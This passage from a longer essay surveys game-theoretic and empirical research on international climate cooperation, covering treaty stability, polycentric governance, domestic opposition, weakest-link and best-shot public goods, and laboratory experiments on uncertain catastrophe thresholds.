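Their result depends on who has to punish a breach. In Barrett's repeated game, a large group would rather forgive a breach than suspend cooperation for a round while the offender makes amends, so with *b* and *d* both at 3 and *c* at 4, only two countries could sustain full cooperation. If four countries instead form two pairs and one country cheats, only its partner stops cooperating. The partner gets 9 in that round by punishing and 8 by forgiving, so it punishes. The other pair would prefer it to forgive, but they belong to a different treaty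 and have no say in its decision.

The same reasoning extends to the 150-country game in which cooperating costs 2.5. A single treaty has only three members, but if the other countries also formed treaties of three, there would be fifty treaties and everyone would cooperate. If a country left its treaty, its two partners would stop cooperating, and it would get 147 instead of 147.5. It would do even worse by moving to another treaty.

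This solution is complete only if cooperation is all or nothing. In the ten-country example, each country chooses how much to abate, and members of a three-country treaty abate only 120 units each, when 400 would be best. Three such treaties and one outsider would close about 36% of the gap between separate action and full cooperation, compared with 12% for one treaty. With 190 countries, 63 treaties of three would include all but one country, yet close only about 2% of the gap, because each member would still abate 120 units when the best amount is 7,600.

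Osmani and Tol studied two agreements among countries that differ from one another. According to a column on VoxEU, an economics website, they found that a second agreement helps noticeably when there are few countries but hardly at all when there are many. If a handful of two hundred countries form a treaty, only a handful of the rest will form a second, leaving most countries outside both. When there are few countries, two treaties can include most of them. The column concludes that splitting the United Nations talks into smaller groups would not help, but that negotiating with only the twenty or so largest emitters would, even if those talks ended in two or three competing treaties.

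The column also argues that there cannot be many treaties relative to the number of countries, because members must not want to leave any treaty or switch to another, and the number of such conditions grows quickly. This is reasonable to expect when countries differ. The fifty treaties above meet all the conditions only because the countries are identical.

*A Bottom-up Institutional Approach to Cooperative Governance of Risky Commons* (2013), by Vítor Vasconcelos, Francisco Santos and Jorge Pacheco, uses a model to compare local and global punishment. Players meet in small groups, and each group risks a loss if too few of its members contribute. Some players also pay towards an institution that fines free riders, but it operates only if enough players support it. Over time, players tend to copy those who do better. Local institutions, one for each group, led to widespread cooperation, especially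 when players thought the risk was low. A single global institution increased cooperation only slightly.

Uneven support is part of the explanation. Suppose 20% of players would pay for an institution, and it needs the support of 25%. A global institution never gets started. But if players form groups of four at random, 59% of the groups will contain at least one supporter, which is all a group of four needs. If 30% would pay, the global institution does better, because it covers everyone while local ones cover only 76% of groups. Local institutions are therefore most useful for getting cooperation started. The model also differs from the climate in that each group protects itself from its own loss, whereas a group of countries that fined its free riders for polluting would share the benefit with countries outside the group.

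### Whether there has to be a state in the background

Barrett objects that Ostrom's local groups work in places where a central government could at least step in. His example is Alanya, where national legislation had given the cooperative its authority. Countries have no government above them, so he warns against applying lessons from villages to treaties.

Ostrom's own work partly supports him. Her seventh principle requires a government that respects the users' rules, and she expected larger units to deal with free riders and "local tyrants". Vincent Ostrom later defined a polycentric order as one in which independent elements adjust to one another "within a general system of rules", but that general system is weak between countries.

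But most of the efforts Ostrom described were not between countries. Berkeley can enforce its property tax because California and its courts back it, and the European Union can fine a power station. Barrett's objection therefore applies fully only at the global level, where she agreed that a treaty was needed. This does not explain why a national government would support such efforts if most of the climate benefit goes abroad.

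A larger government can also stop a smaller one. In June 2025, the United States revoked California's federal permission to set stricter emission rules for cars, and California sued. Similar imbalances exist between countries. Eyal Benvenisti and George Downs argued in 2007 that powerful states benefit from having many separate institutions, because they can choose the one that suits them and leave when it doesn't. A club of the twenty largest emitters might reach a deal more easily, but it would exclude the small island states that rising seas threaten most. However, a seat at the United Nations talks has not given those states much control over what large emitters do.

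### Whether local cuts add to national ones

A city's emissions cut may not lower its country's total. If the country caps emissions and lets companies trade permits, a city that closes a coal plant frees up permits that let somebody else pollute more. The closure lowers national emissions only if the government also lowers the cap, or if there was no binding cap. Lawrence Goulder and two colleagues found a similar problem in 2012 with a plan by fourteen American states to limit emissions from new cars. Federal rules applied to each manufacturer's average across the country, so a manufacturer that sold cleaner cars in those states could sell dirtier ones elsewhere. In their simulations, this and other leakage cancelled most of the emissions reductions.

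Pollution can also move across a border to places a scheme doesn't cover, which is called leakage. The Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, a group of states in the American northeast, has made power stations buy permits for their carbon dioxide since 2009. Harrison Fell and Peter Maniloff found in 2018 that coal plants in those states produced less electricity as a result and that gas plants in neighbouring states produced more. Total emissions still fell, because gas is cleaner than coal, but by less than the participating states' own figures suggested. Söhnke Bartram, Kewei Hou and Sehoon Kim found in 2022 that after California introduced its permit scheme, companies short of money moved some of their emissions to plants in other states. Ostrom listed leakage among the main problems of polycentric efforts and did not claim to have solved it.

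Adding up pledges is difficult as well. If a wind farm saves 10 tonnes of emissions, the company that buys the power, the city it operates in and the surrounding region may each count all 10. *Beyond National Climate Action* (2020), by Takeshi Kuramochi and colleagues, tried to remove such overlaps. It covered pledges by 79 regions, about 6,000 cities and nearly 1,600 companies in ten large economies. If all of them kept their pledges, the ten economies' emissions in 2030 would be 3.8% to 5.5% lower than under existing national policies. That reduction is useful but small for so many participants, and the estimate assumes that nobody else does less in response.

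More recent evidence on whether companies keep such promises is mixed. In *Limited Accountability and Awareness of Corporate Emissions Target Outcomes* (2025), Xiaoyan Jiang, Shawn Kim and Shirley Lu followed 1,041 companies whose emissions targets ended in 2020. About 60% met their targets, 9% missed them, and 31% stopped reporting. The companies that missed their targets faced almost no press coverage and no clear reaction from investors. Hardly anyone was checking whether these companies kept their promises, although Ostrom's theory relies on people noticing who has done their share.

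## The view that domestic conflict, not free riding, is the main obstacle

Nearly all the models so far treat a country as a single player with one set of costs and benefits. But a carbon tax that benefits a country overall can still put its coal miners out of work, and the mining industry may be powerful enough to block the tax. Some political scientists think such conflicts explain climate policy better than free riding does. In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma*, Aklin and Mildenberger (2020) reviewed data, archives and interviews with political elites, and concluded that the evidence for the free-riding theory is weak given the theory's influence.

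### Two predictions about what governments do

According to Aklin and Mildenberger, the free-riding theory predicts that governments will make their climate policies depend on what other governments do, and that they will do little unless a treaty restrains free riders. They report that neither prediction fits the record.

Cases that support this view are easy to find. Finland, Norway and Sweden were all taxing carbon by 1991, before there was a climate treaty. The European Union ratified the Kyoto Protocol in 2002, a year after the United States had rejected it. In Australia, a Labor government introduced a carbon price in 2012, and a conservative government repealed it in 2014 after winning an election, although other countries' policies had changed little in between.

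American policy looks more conditional on what other countries do. In 1997 the Senate passed the Byrd-Hagel resolution, which opposed any climate treaty that did not also require new commitments from developing countries. President George W. Bush later criticised Kyoto for demanding too little of them. These objections could reflect a real fear of free riding, but a senator from a coal state could also demand reciprocity to block a treaty he would have opposed anyway. Aklin and Mildenberger acknowledge that the two theories often predict the same behaviour.

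### Owners with something to lose

Colgan, Green and Hale (2021), in *Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change*, describe a domestic conflict between owners of assets that cause climate change, such as oil fields, cattle farms and car plants, and owners of assets that climate change threatens, such as coastal property and fisheries. Workers are part of the conflict too, because their skills can lose value. In Bełchatów, a Polish town of about 60,000 people, one company's coal mine and power plants employ 8,000 people and generate a fifth of the country's electricity. Colgan and colleagues call such conflicts "existential" because one side or the other may lose everything it depends on.

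Fossil fuel companies had an early advantage because they were few, rich and already organised, while the people threatened by warming were scattered and mostly unaware of it. This is Olson's argument about large groups, applied within a country.

The theory also distinguishes free riding from obstruction. A free rider wants other countries to cut their emissions, but an oil exporter does not, because it would sell less oil. Saudi Arabia worked hard to undermine a report by the United Nations' climate science panel on limiting warming to 1.5°C, and Colgan and colleagues see this as an attempt to stop anyone from acting. If Saudi Arabia would rather have nobody cut emissions than everybody, it is not in a prisoners' dilemma. A guarantee that others would do their share would then give it no reason to join a treaty, though compensation might.

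Policy can change the balance between the two sides. A law that makes coal plants less valuable also leaves their owners with less money and influence to fight the next law. Some companies change sides, as carmakers did when they began to expect profits from electric vehicles. Governments can also pay the losers to drop their opposition, which is the domestic version of a side payment. These payments have a similar weakness to those between countries, because owners who expect a better offer later will hold out for it.

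An essay on E-IR, a website about international relations, questions whether the owners of threatened assets will ever have much influence. The Netherlands, much of which lies below sea level, has been a lukewarm leader on climate, and the Maldives has campaigned abroad but done little at home. Colgan and colleagues expect these owners to organise as the damage becomes more visible, and point out that investors with $22 trillion in assets wrote to the G20 in 2017 to support the Paris Agreement. But free riding may partly explain why the owners are weak. A hotel owner in the Maldives needs the whole world to cut emissions and gains almost nothing if the Maldives does so alone, whereas the owner of a coal plant could lose everything because of his own government's policy.

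### Why a free rider may act unconditionally

Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Comment*, object that neither of the predictions Aklin and Mildenberger tested follows from standard models of collective action. In the ten-country example, for instance, a country's best choice is *w*/*c*, or 40 units, whether the others abate nothing or 400 units each.

Such a country acts without a treaty and ignores what others do. It is still free riding, because the ten countries together would do best at 400 units each. An observer who looked for reciprocity and inaction would find neither and might wrongly conclude that there was no free riding.

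Other versions of the model predict the opposite of reciprocity. Suppose the first unit of abatement is worth 14 to each country, and the value of the next unit falls by 0.01 with every unit any country abates. If the other nine countries abate 40 units each, the tenth also abates 40. If the nine double their abatement, the tenth cuts back to about 26. Governments match one another's abatement mainly in repeated games, where each threatens to stop if the others do. A lack of matching is therefore evidence that countries are not enforcing cooperation in this way, but weak evidence about whether they free ride.

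Aklin and Mildenberger replied in *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics* (2023). The complaint in the title is fair but limited. Kennard and Schnakenberg defend the theory against a failed test, but they don't offer a test it has passed. And if the theory allows a country to do more, less or the same when others do more, observing how countries react to one another cannot refute it.

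### Whether voters want to wait for other countries

A democratic government can credibly threaten to abandon its climate policy only if voters would let it. *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change* (Tingley and Tomz 2013) found little public support for abandoning it. In a 2009 survey of the United States and twelve European countries, 79% of people wanted to do as much as possible about climate change even if others did less. In a World Bank poll of sixteen countries, 86% wanted their country to act whether or not the others reached an agreement at the Copenhagen summit, and 8% wanted it to act only if the others reached one. People who expected climate policy to raise energy prices were at least as willing to act unconditionally.

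Tingley and Tomz also asked 708 American adults what the United States should do if most other countries changed their use of fossil fuels. They scored the answers from −100, for a large increase in American use, to 100, for a large cut.

| If most other countries... | Average answer |
|---|---|
| Keep their use the same | 53 |
| Cut it a little | 64 |
| Cut it a lot | Over 70 |

When other countries used more fossil fuel, the average answer barely changed. Some people wanted to do less in response, but about as many wanted to do more to compensate. Over half gave the same answer in every case, and 23% consistently followed what other countries did.

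So foreign cuts encouraged these Americans to cut emissions too, but foreign pollution did not make them want to pollute more. Many were also willing to impose trade sanctions on polluters, particularly those breaking a treaty, which suggests that voters would accept issue linkage more readily than tit for tat over emissions. The survey has weaknesses. Everyone saw all five scenarios, so some people may have tried to look consistent, and 53% of the sample were Democrats, although the pattern was similar among Republicans. A 2017 review by Liam McGrath and Thomas Bernauer also found that people's support for a policy depended more on their own outlook and the policy's cost than on what other countries were doing.

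More recent work gives other countries a larger role. Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger (2023), in *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*, ran three experiments in ten large emitters. Unconditional foreign pledges raised public support for climate action, but offers to cut emissions if others do, which theories of reciprocity recommend, did not. *They reduce, we reduce* reports a survey of 4,000 people in China, India, Japan and the United States. Those who thought other countries were making an effort were more supportive of climate policy at home. This is only a correlation, and people who already care about the climate may be more inclined to believe that others do.

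Most of these results can be reconciled, because a voter can want the government to act whatever other countries do and still want it to do more when others join in. But a voter who tells a pollster that the country should do as much as it can has not said how much that is, and could mean 40 units or 400.

### Whether governments follow one another

*Learning and Free-Riding in International Climate Policymaking* (Melnick, 2025) examines climate laws passed between 1990 and 2024 in 199 countries and the European Union, along with two indices of how strict climate and environmental policies are. Countries passed more laws in the year after other countries passed more. When the average strictness of other countries' policies rose by one point, the strictness of a country's own policies rose by about 0.85 points the following year, after allowing for its own long-term trend.

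Melnick's explanation is that governments learn from one another. Nobody is certain whether green policies will pay off economically. When a country adopts them, it signals that it expects them to pay off, which makes other governments more optimistic. In his model, governments are still tempted to free ride, but learning can outweigh that temptation in countries optimistic enough to accept the risk.

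The correlation counts against models in which each country does less when others do more. But in any one year, the average for all other countries is almost the same for every country, so anything that affected the whole world could produce the same pattern. Cheaper solar panels, for example, would make stricter policies more attractive in both Chile and Denmark, even if neither government paid attention to the other. Melnick says these results are not causal.

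### Signing treaties with the next election in mind

A single model can also combine domestic and international explanations. In 1988, Robert Putnam described diplomacy as a two-level game, in which a government bargains with foreign governments while needing support at home. Battaglini and Harstad develop this idea in *The Political Economy of Weak Treaties* (2020), where governments negotiate with their own re-election in mind.

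The following example shows how an election can make a weak treaty attractive. Suppose a cut in emissions costs a country 10. The Green party values the cut at 12, the Brown party at 2 and the typical voter at 6. Both parties and the voter equally dislike the penalty for breaking a treaty, such as a damaged reputation.

| Penalty for breaking the treaty | Green government | Brown government | On this issue, the voter prefers |
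|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no treaty) | Cuts | Does not cut | Brown |
| 5 | Cuts | Does not cut | Green |
| 9 | Cuts | Cuts | Neither |

Without a treaty, the voter sides with the Browns because the cut costs more than it is worth to him. With a penalty of 5, he wants the treaty kept and only the Greens would keep it, so he sides with them. With a penalty of 9, both parties would keep it, so the issue no longer wins votes for either. A Green government that wants to stay in office therefore chooses the weaker treaty, knowing that the country may break it if the Browns win. If it expects to lose the election and cares mainly about emissions, it prefers the stronger one, which would bind its successor.

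Battaglini and Harstad conclude that electoral concerns lead governments to sign treaties that promise too much and are too weak to ensure that countries comply. They offer what they call preliminary evidence. In their model, governments may choose a weak treaty even when they could have a strong one, whereas Barrett would explain a weak treaty as the most that sovereign states can enforce.

Binding a successor is difficult in practice because the people a treaty is meant to bind often have a say in approving it. An American president needs two-thirds of the Senate to ratify a treaty. Barack Obama joined the Paris Agreement without Senate approval, and his successor could leave it the same way.

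### How far countries fall short of their own interests

We can compare the two explanations more directly by asking whether countries do as much as would benefit them if they acted alone. Free riding can explain why a country does no more than that, but not why it does less. In the ten-country example, suppose fossil fuel owners hold every country to 20 units instead of 40. Each country's net benefit is then 1,950. Overcoming the owners everywhere would raise it to 3,800, and full cooperation would raise it to 20,000. Domestic conflict is the smaller obstacle here because nine-tenths of the benefit of each unit goes abroad. Domestic conflict would matter more if more of the benefit stayed at home.

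Ian Parry, Chandara Veung and Dirk Heine estimated in 2014 that a carbon price averaging $57.50 a tonne would have been in the twenty largest emitters' own interest in 2010. They left climate benefits aside and counted only local ones, such as healthier air from burning less coal. Hardly any country charged that much. A country that raised its price to this level would have gained even if no other country did the same, so its failure to do so needs a domestic explanation.

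But those prices would have cut the twenty countries' emissions by only 13.5%. Colgan and colleagues wrote in 2020 that global emissions would have to halve within a decade to leave an even chance of keeping warming to 1.5°C. Clean energy has become much cheaper since 2010, so countries can probably cut more now out of self-interest. Once a country has made the cuts that benefit it, any further cut costs it more than it gains, and free riding becomes an obstacle even where no coal company opposes it.

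## Whether the total, the weakest or the best effort counts

The treaty models described so far mostly add countries' efforts together, so a tonne of pollution avoided counts the same whoever avoids it. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that many public goods work differently. *Transnational public goods* (Arce and Sandler, 2001) retells his example of a circular island protected by a dyke. If each resident maintains one stretch, the sea comes in at the lowest, so the lowest stretch determines everyone's safety. A resident gains nothing by building higher than the lowest neighbour, and would flood their own land along with everyone else's by building lower. Free riding, the basis of Barrett's pessimism about treaties, therefore brings no benefit here.

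### Rules for combining efforts

Economists use the term "aggregation technology" for the rule that turns separate efforts into overall supply. Hirshleifer compared three such rules. The table shows the result of each for three countries whose efforts are 2, 5 and 8.

| Rule | Total supply | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Summation | *q*₁ + *q*₂ + *q*₃ | 15 |
| Weakest link | min(*q*₁, *q*₂, *q*₃) | 2 |
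| Best shot | max(*q*₁, *q*₂, *q*₃) | 8 |

Cutting greenhouse gases follows the summation rule. Eradicating a disease is a weakest-link problem, because it can spread again from any country where it survives. Smallpox had disappeared from most of the world by the early 1970s, but travellers could still carry it back until Somalia ended its last outbreak in 1977. Inventing a vaccine is close to a best-shot problem, since one success can serve everybody.

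In a weighted sum, some efforts count for more than others. Sulphur from power stations falls mostly on the country that emits it and on its downwind neighbours, so each country has its own set of weights. If a country's weights for the three efforts are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, its supply is 1 + 1.5 + 0.8 = 3.3. A country whose pollution mostly blows abroad has little reason to clean it up. Arce and Sandler note that Britain did not sign the 1985 Helsinki Protocol, which required a 30% cut, and that its exposure to its own and other countries' sulphur differed greatly from that of the other countries.

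There are also softer versions of the two extreme rules. Under a "weaker-link" rule, the smallest effort matters most but the others still help, as when several countries fight a crop pest. Under a "better-shot" rule, the largest matters most. Jonas Salk's polio vaccine and Albert Sabin's are Arce and Sandler's example, because the second-best vaccine was useful too. Cornes and Hartley (2006), in *Weak Links, Good Shots and other Public Good Games*, use a general formula that covers all these cases. With three equally weighted countries, it is

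*Q* = [(*q*₁^*r* + *q*₂^*r* + *q*₃^*r*)/3]^(1/*r*)

When *r* is 1, supply is the average effort, here 5. When *r* is −1, supply is about 3.6. One more unit from the country supplying 2 would then raise supply by 0.92, while one more from the country supplying 8 would raise it by 0.06. When *r* is 2, supply is about 5.6 and the largest effort matters most. As *r* falls towards minus infinity, supply approaches 2, the weakest link, and as *r* rises towards infinity, it approaches 8, the best shot.

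### How the rule changes the game

We can apply each rule to the ten-country example, where a unit of supply is worth 10 to every country and an effort of *q* costs 0.125*q*².

| Rule | When countries act separately | Total net benefit | Best for all ten | Total net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summation | Each supplies 40 | 38,000 | Each supplies 400 | 200,000 |
| Weakest link | All match, at any level up to 40 | 0 to 2,000 | Each supplies 40 | 2,000 |
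| Best shot | One supplies 40 | 3,800 | One supplies 400 | 20,000 |

Under the weakest-link rule, raising supply by one unit takes one more unit from every country. Each country pays for its own unit and receives a benefit of 10, so it is willing to supply up to 40. That is also the best level for the ten countries together, because the next unit would cost them 100 in total and be worth 100. The most that a self-interested country will supply equals the best level for the group, however many countries there are. But if the others supply only 15, the tenth country will supply only 15 too. This is an assurance game, and the countries may settle on a low level because they don't trust one another to go higher.

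Under the best-shot rule, the country that acts gets 200 and the other nine get 400 each, so every country would like another to do it, as in the game of chicken. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, concludes that the country with the most to gain relative to its costs will act. But it will supply far too little. To supply 400 units, it would need at least 16,200 from the others, or 1,800 each. Each of them would still be better off, with 2,200 instead of 400, but would prefer the other eight to pay. Financing the good therefore follows the summation rule, even though the good itself is best shot, and countries free ride on each other's payments.

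The softer rules can bring it back too. In one of Arce and Sandler's weaker-link examples, two countries can each contribute 0, 1 or 2 units. One country's net payoffs are as follows.

| | Other gives 0 | Other gives 1 | Other gives 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives 0 | 0 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Gives 1 | 1 | 2 | 4.5 |
| Gives 2 | −0.5 | 2.5 | 4 |

Both countries would get 4 if each gave 2, but either could then get 4.5 by giving 1. In the only stable outcomes where neither country randomises, one country gives 1 unit and gets 1, while the other gives nothing and gets 3. In another example, where extra units lose value more slowly, both giving 2 is an equilibrium. So we can't tell which game countries are playing just from knowing that a good is weaker-link. We also need to know how quickly the benefits of further effort decline.

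### When one country cares less than the rest

If countries are identical, a weakest-link treaty only has to help them agree on the highest level of effort they all want. If they differ, the least interested country limits the level everyone gets. Varian shows that adding people whose costs of effort vary makes a weakest-link system less reliable, because a larger group is more likely to include someone with a very high cost.

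Caparrós and Finus (2020), in *Public good agreements under the weakest‐link technology*, apply the usual membership game to this problem. They find that, without payments between countries, treaties fail whenever countries differ in how much they want the good. A treaty can raise supply only if its least interested member provides more than it wants to, and that member then does better by leaving. With payments, some treaty that raises supply is always stable.

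Whether a treaty of all countries can hold depends on how much each country values the good. Suppose there are three countries, each of which can supply *q* units at a cost of *q*²/2, and a unit is worth a different amount to each. The last two columns show the results of McGinty's test, which compares a treaty's total net benefit with the sum of what each member could get if it were the only one to leave.

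| Value of a unit to each country | Supply without a treaty | Supply under a full treaty | Total net benefit without and with it | Sum of what each gets by leaving | Does it hold with payments? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 8 | 2 | 4 | 18 and 24 | 18 | Yes |
| 2, 5, 5 | 2 | 4 | 18 and 24 | 24.75 | No |
| 3, 3, 6 | 3 | 4 | 22.5 and 24 | 22.5 | Yes |

In the first case, the keen country knows that supply will fall back to 2 if it leaves, so it pays the other two to stay. In the second, either keen country can leave and expect the other to keep paying the reluctant one. But a treaty between the reluctant country and one keen country holds. It raises supply to 3.5 and captures 94% of the possible gain, while the other keen country pays nothing.

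The third case resembles Barrett's paradox in that the treaty holds but adds only 1.5, because the least interested countries were already doing nearly enough. Caparrós and Finus find that the differences among countries that make treaties stable often come with small gains.

A larger treaty can also be easier to sustain than a smaller one, which is unusual under summation. Caparrós and Finus (2016), the working-paper version, gives an example where all four countries can sustain a treaty with payments, but the three least interested cannot sustain one alone. The fourth gains enough from higher supply to pay the others.

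### What players do in the laboratory

All of these treaty results assume that countries settle on the highest level that none of them would undercut, and experiments show that people sometimes do. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested all three rules in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*. When players moved in turn, the results strongly confirmed the theory, which predicts the least free riding under weakest link and the most under best shot. When players chose at the same time, they made only partial progress towards the ideal.

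Taking turns helps under the weakest-link rule because the first player can contribute a large amount, knowing that the second will see it and gain by matching it. Players who choose at the same time have to guess how much the other will contribute.

Guessing what others will do becomes harder in larger groups. Gillet and Van Vugt report that the prediction of efficient weakest-link play held well with two players and fairly well with three, but less well in larger groups. In a well-known 1990 experiment by John Van Huyck and colleagues, groups of about fifteen soon fell to the lowest effort allowed.

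Communication can help groups meet a target. In a more recent experiment in Vienna, students in groups of ten each had 20 tokens, and everyone in a group lost €15 if it missed its target. The weakest-link rule required every player to give at least 15 tokens, while the summation rule required the group to give 150 in total. Without communication, three groups in ten met the target under each rule. After players exchanged non-binding pledges, nine in ten met it under weakest link and six in ten under summation.

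The advantage reversed when players knew only that the target lay between 10 and 20 tokens each, or between 100 and 200 for the group. Even with pledges, the average chance of success was 15% under weakest link and 50% under summation. About 5% of the weakest-link players gave nothing, and the others could not make up for them. If each player has a 5% chance of giving nothing, a group of ten has a 60% chance of including no such player, and a group of fifty has an 8% chance. Unlike these students, countries can watch one another and adjust over many years, but they also want different things, whereas the students all had the same stakes.

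### Restraint, and too much supply

Some public goods consist of not doing something. Barrett's 2007 book *Why Cooperate?* calls this category mutual restraint and includes bans on nuclear testing. Countries' efforts can combine in different ways within this category, so the label alone doesn't determine which game they are playing, whether the restraint concerns weapons or advanced AI. Each nuclear test in the atmosphere adds some fallout, so restraint from testing works roughly like a sum, and every country may be tempted to run a few tests. Keeping the smallpox virus contained is closer to a weakest link, because one escape could undo the eradication campaign.

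Solar geoengineering would require countries to hold back, whereas the usual worry is that they will do too little. The best-known method is to spray reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. By some estimates, this would cost a few billion dollars a year, which many governments could afford. The country that wants the most cooling can therefore impose it on everyone else, which the economist Martin Weitzman called a "free driver" problem.

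Suppose three countries want 0, 0.5 and 1.5 degrees of cooling, and each suffers a loss equal to the square of the distance from its ideal. If the third country cools the planet by 1.5 degrees, the combined loss is 3.25, compared with 2.5 under no cooling and about 1.17 at two-thirds of a degree, the level that minimizes the combined loss. As in the best-shot case, one country determines the supply, but here the others want it to do less.

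Weitzman proposed that countries vote and that any increase require more than a simple majority. If two of the three countries had to agree, they would stop at 0.5 degrees, and the combined loss would be 1.25. Someone would still have to make the third country respect the vote. The political scientist Joshua Horton argued in 2011 that fears of a state acting alone are exaggerated, because other states could retaliate or interfere, and the programme would need their tolerance for decades. Their ability to obstruct it would restore some of the need for agreement, though it would protect weak countries less than powerful ones.

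### What this means for treaties

The rule affects which treaty terms are credible. A requirement that all ten countries ratify is hard to believe under summation, but it is credible under a strict weakest-link rule because nine countries gain nothing by going ahead if the tenth does nothing. Such a treaty also needs a way to check every member. Before declaring smallpox eradicated, the World Health Organization sent international commissions to confirm that the disease was gone from countries where it had recently spread.

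If a country stays out because it can't afford to take part, helping it makes more sense than punishing it. *On the voluntary provision of “weakest‐link” public goods* (Barbieri and Malueg, 2019) shows that lowering even one player's costs can benefit everyone when players don't know one another's costs. For best-shot goods, governments need to agree on who will act and how the others will pay.

The case for many overlapping efforts also depends on the rule. When cities and companies cut emissions, their cuts add to the total if nobody else does less in response. Under a weakest-link rule, ninety successful programmes cannot make up for one that is missing. Under a best-shot rule, a second successful effort is wasted, but nobody knows beforehand which effort will succeed. If three research teams each have an independent 50% chance of finding a vaccine, the chance that at least one succeeds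 is 87.5%, so some duplication is worth paying for.

### When the rule is in dispute

Brooks objects in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods* that people in most of the usual examples don't have to accept the lowest contribution made by others. An islander could build a wall around their own house, and a country can make itself much safer by vaccinating its own population even when its neighbours don't vaccinate theirs. The question then is whether protecting everyone together is cheaper than each country protecting itself.

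Whether the total, the weakest or the best effort counts can also depend on the goal. Eradicating measles would require success everywhere, but vaccinating more people anywhere can reduce deaths. Efforts to reduce deaths add up, so a government that gives up on eradication moves from a weakest-link problem to something closer to a summation problem.

Different parts of climate policy follow different rules. Emission cuts add up, while research on clean technology is a better-shot good, because other countries can use the best design and also learn from the rest. A country may therefore free ride on emission cuts and still lead in research, particularly if its companies can sell the result. Barrett's model, in which treaties stay small, describes free riding on emission cuts well but explains little about research.

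## Whether fear of a threshold makes countries cooperate

The harm from climate change may not shrink smoothly as countries' combined emission cuts grow. Beyond some level of warming an ice sheet could start to collapse, and cuts that fell just short of preventing this would not avert the most important harm. Economists call the total effort needed to avoid such a large collective loss a threshold. In 2013 Barrett argued that a known threshold can turn the prisoners' dilemma of climate policy into an assurance game, in which countries only have to trust one another to do their share, but that uncertainty about where the threshold lies can turn it back into a prisoners' dilemma.

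### When countries know where the threshold is

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this theory with a game in which ten players can each buy up to 20 chips, which represent abatement. A player's first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip bought pays €0.05 to each of the ten players.

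Without a threshold, the game is a prisoners' dilemma. A cheap chip is worth €0.50 to the group but only €0.05 to its buyer, who pays €0.10 for it. The group would do best if everyone bought ten cheap chips, but each player does best by buying none. Expensive chips cost more than they are worth even to the whole group.

Now suppose that every player loses €15 unless the group buys at least 150 chips. If everyone buys 15, each pays €6, receives €7.50 and comes out €1.50 ahead. A player who bought none would save the €6, but the group would miss the threshold and that player would end up €8.25 behind. Everyone buying 15 is therefore a Nash equilibrium. Everyone buying nothing is also one, because no player can reach 150 alone.

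The threshold works like a punishment that no country has to carry out, so the others cannot decide to forgive a breach.

A known threshold doesn't determine how much each player contributes, however. Eight of the ten players could reach 150 by buying 18 or 19 chips each while the other two bought none. The eight would each lose €1.50 or €2.50, but they would still buy the chips because missing the threshold would cost them far more. A country that convincingly refuses to contribute may therefore get the others to make up its share, as in the game of chicken. A treaty can help countries agree on shares.

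### When they are unsure

If the threshold is instead equally likely to be anywhere between 140 and 160 chips, each extra chip within that range lowers the chance of catastrophe by one-twentieth. That is worth a twentieth of €15, or €0.75, to the buyer, on top of the usual €0.05. An expensive chip costs €1, so the game is a prisoners' dilemma again, in which a self-interested player won't buy the chip even though it is worth €8 to the group.

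If the range runs only from 145 to 155, each chip lowers the chance of catastrophe by a tenth. It is then worth €1.55 to its buyer, who will buy it if the others are buying enough too. More generally, let *X* be each player's loss from a catastrophe, *b* what a chip pays each player, and *c*_B the price of an expensive chip. If the threshold lies between *Q*min and *Q*max, a player is willing to buy when

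*X*/(*Q*max − *Q*min) + *b* ≥ *c*_B

which rearranges to

*Q*max − *Q*min ≤ *X*/(*c*_B − *b*)

Barrett and Dannenberg call the right-hand side the dividing line. With their numbers, it is 15/0.95, or about 15.8 chips. Avoiding catastrophe can be an equilibrium if the range of possible thresholds is no wider than this. Otherwise, the only equilibrium is for everyone to buy nothing. The same reasoning applies to other feared thresholds, such as the collapse of a fishery or a dangerous level of AI capability.

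Uncertainty about the size of the loss has no such effect. If a catastrophe could cost each player from €5 to €25, a player who cares only about the average still expects to lose €15, and the dividing line stays where it was. In an earlier experiment, Barrett and Dannenberg's *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), cooperation survived uncertainty about the impact of crossing a threshold but collapsed when the threshold's location was uncertain.

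### Either side of the dividing line

In the 2014 study, 500 students at the University of Magdeburg played in groups of ten, with ten groups in each of five treatments. After five practice rounds with changing partners, each player made a non-binding proposal for the group's target and a non-binding pledge of a number of chips. The players then bought their chips once, and a computerised spinning wheel picked the threshold.

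| Possible thresholds | Value to the buyer of an expensive chip within the range | Average bought by the group | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Players who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.05 if it is the 150th | 151 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | €1.55 | 154 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | €0.80 | 117 | None | 55% |
| 135–165 | €0.55 | 113 | None | 46% |
| 100–200 | €0.20 | 77 | None | 18% |

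In the 145–155 treatment, the six groups that weren't certain to avoid catastrophe each had at least a 30% chance of avoiding it. In the 140–160 treatment, no group had any chance, because even the most successful one bought only 139 chips, one short of the lowest possible threshold.

The sudden drop between these two treatments is good evidence for the dividing line, since the average threshold was 150 in both and the ranges differed by only ten chips. The theory did worse on how much people would buy. It predicts that players beyond the line buy nothing, and they bought a good deal, as people usually do in experiments on the prisoners' dilemma. (The 150 and 100–200 results come from the 2012 study, so the two papers are not fully independent.)

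An uncertain threshold may still be better than none. In Barrett and Dannenberg's (2014) *Negotiating to Avoid "Gradual" versus "Dangerous" Climate Change*, groups bought an average of 49 chips when there was no threshold and 77 when the threshold lay somewhere between 100 and 200. The extra chips would reduce gradual warming, but they did almost nothing to prevent the catastrophe because only one group in ten bought more than 100.

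### When players can watch one another

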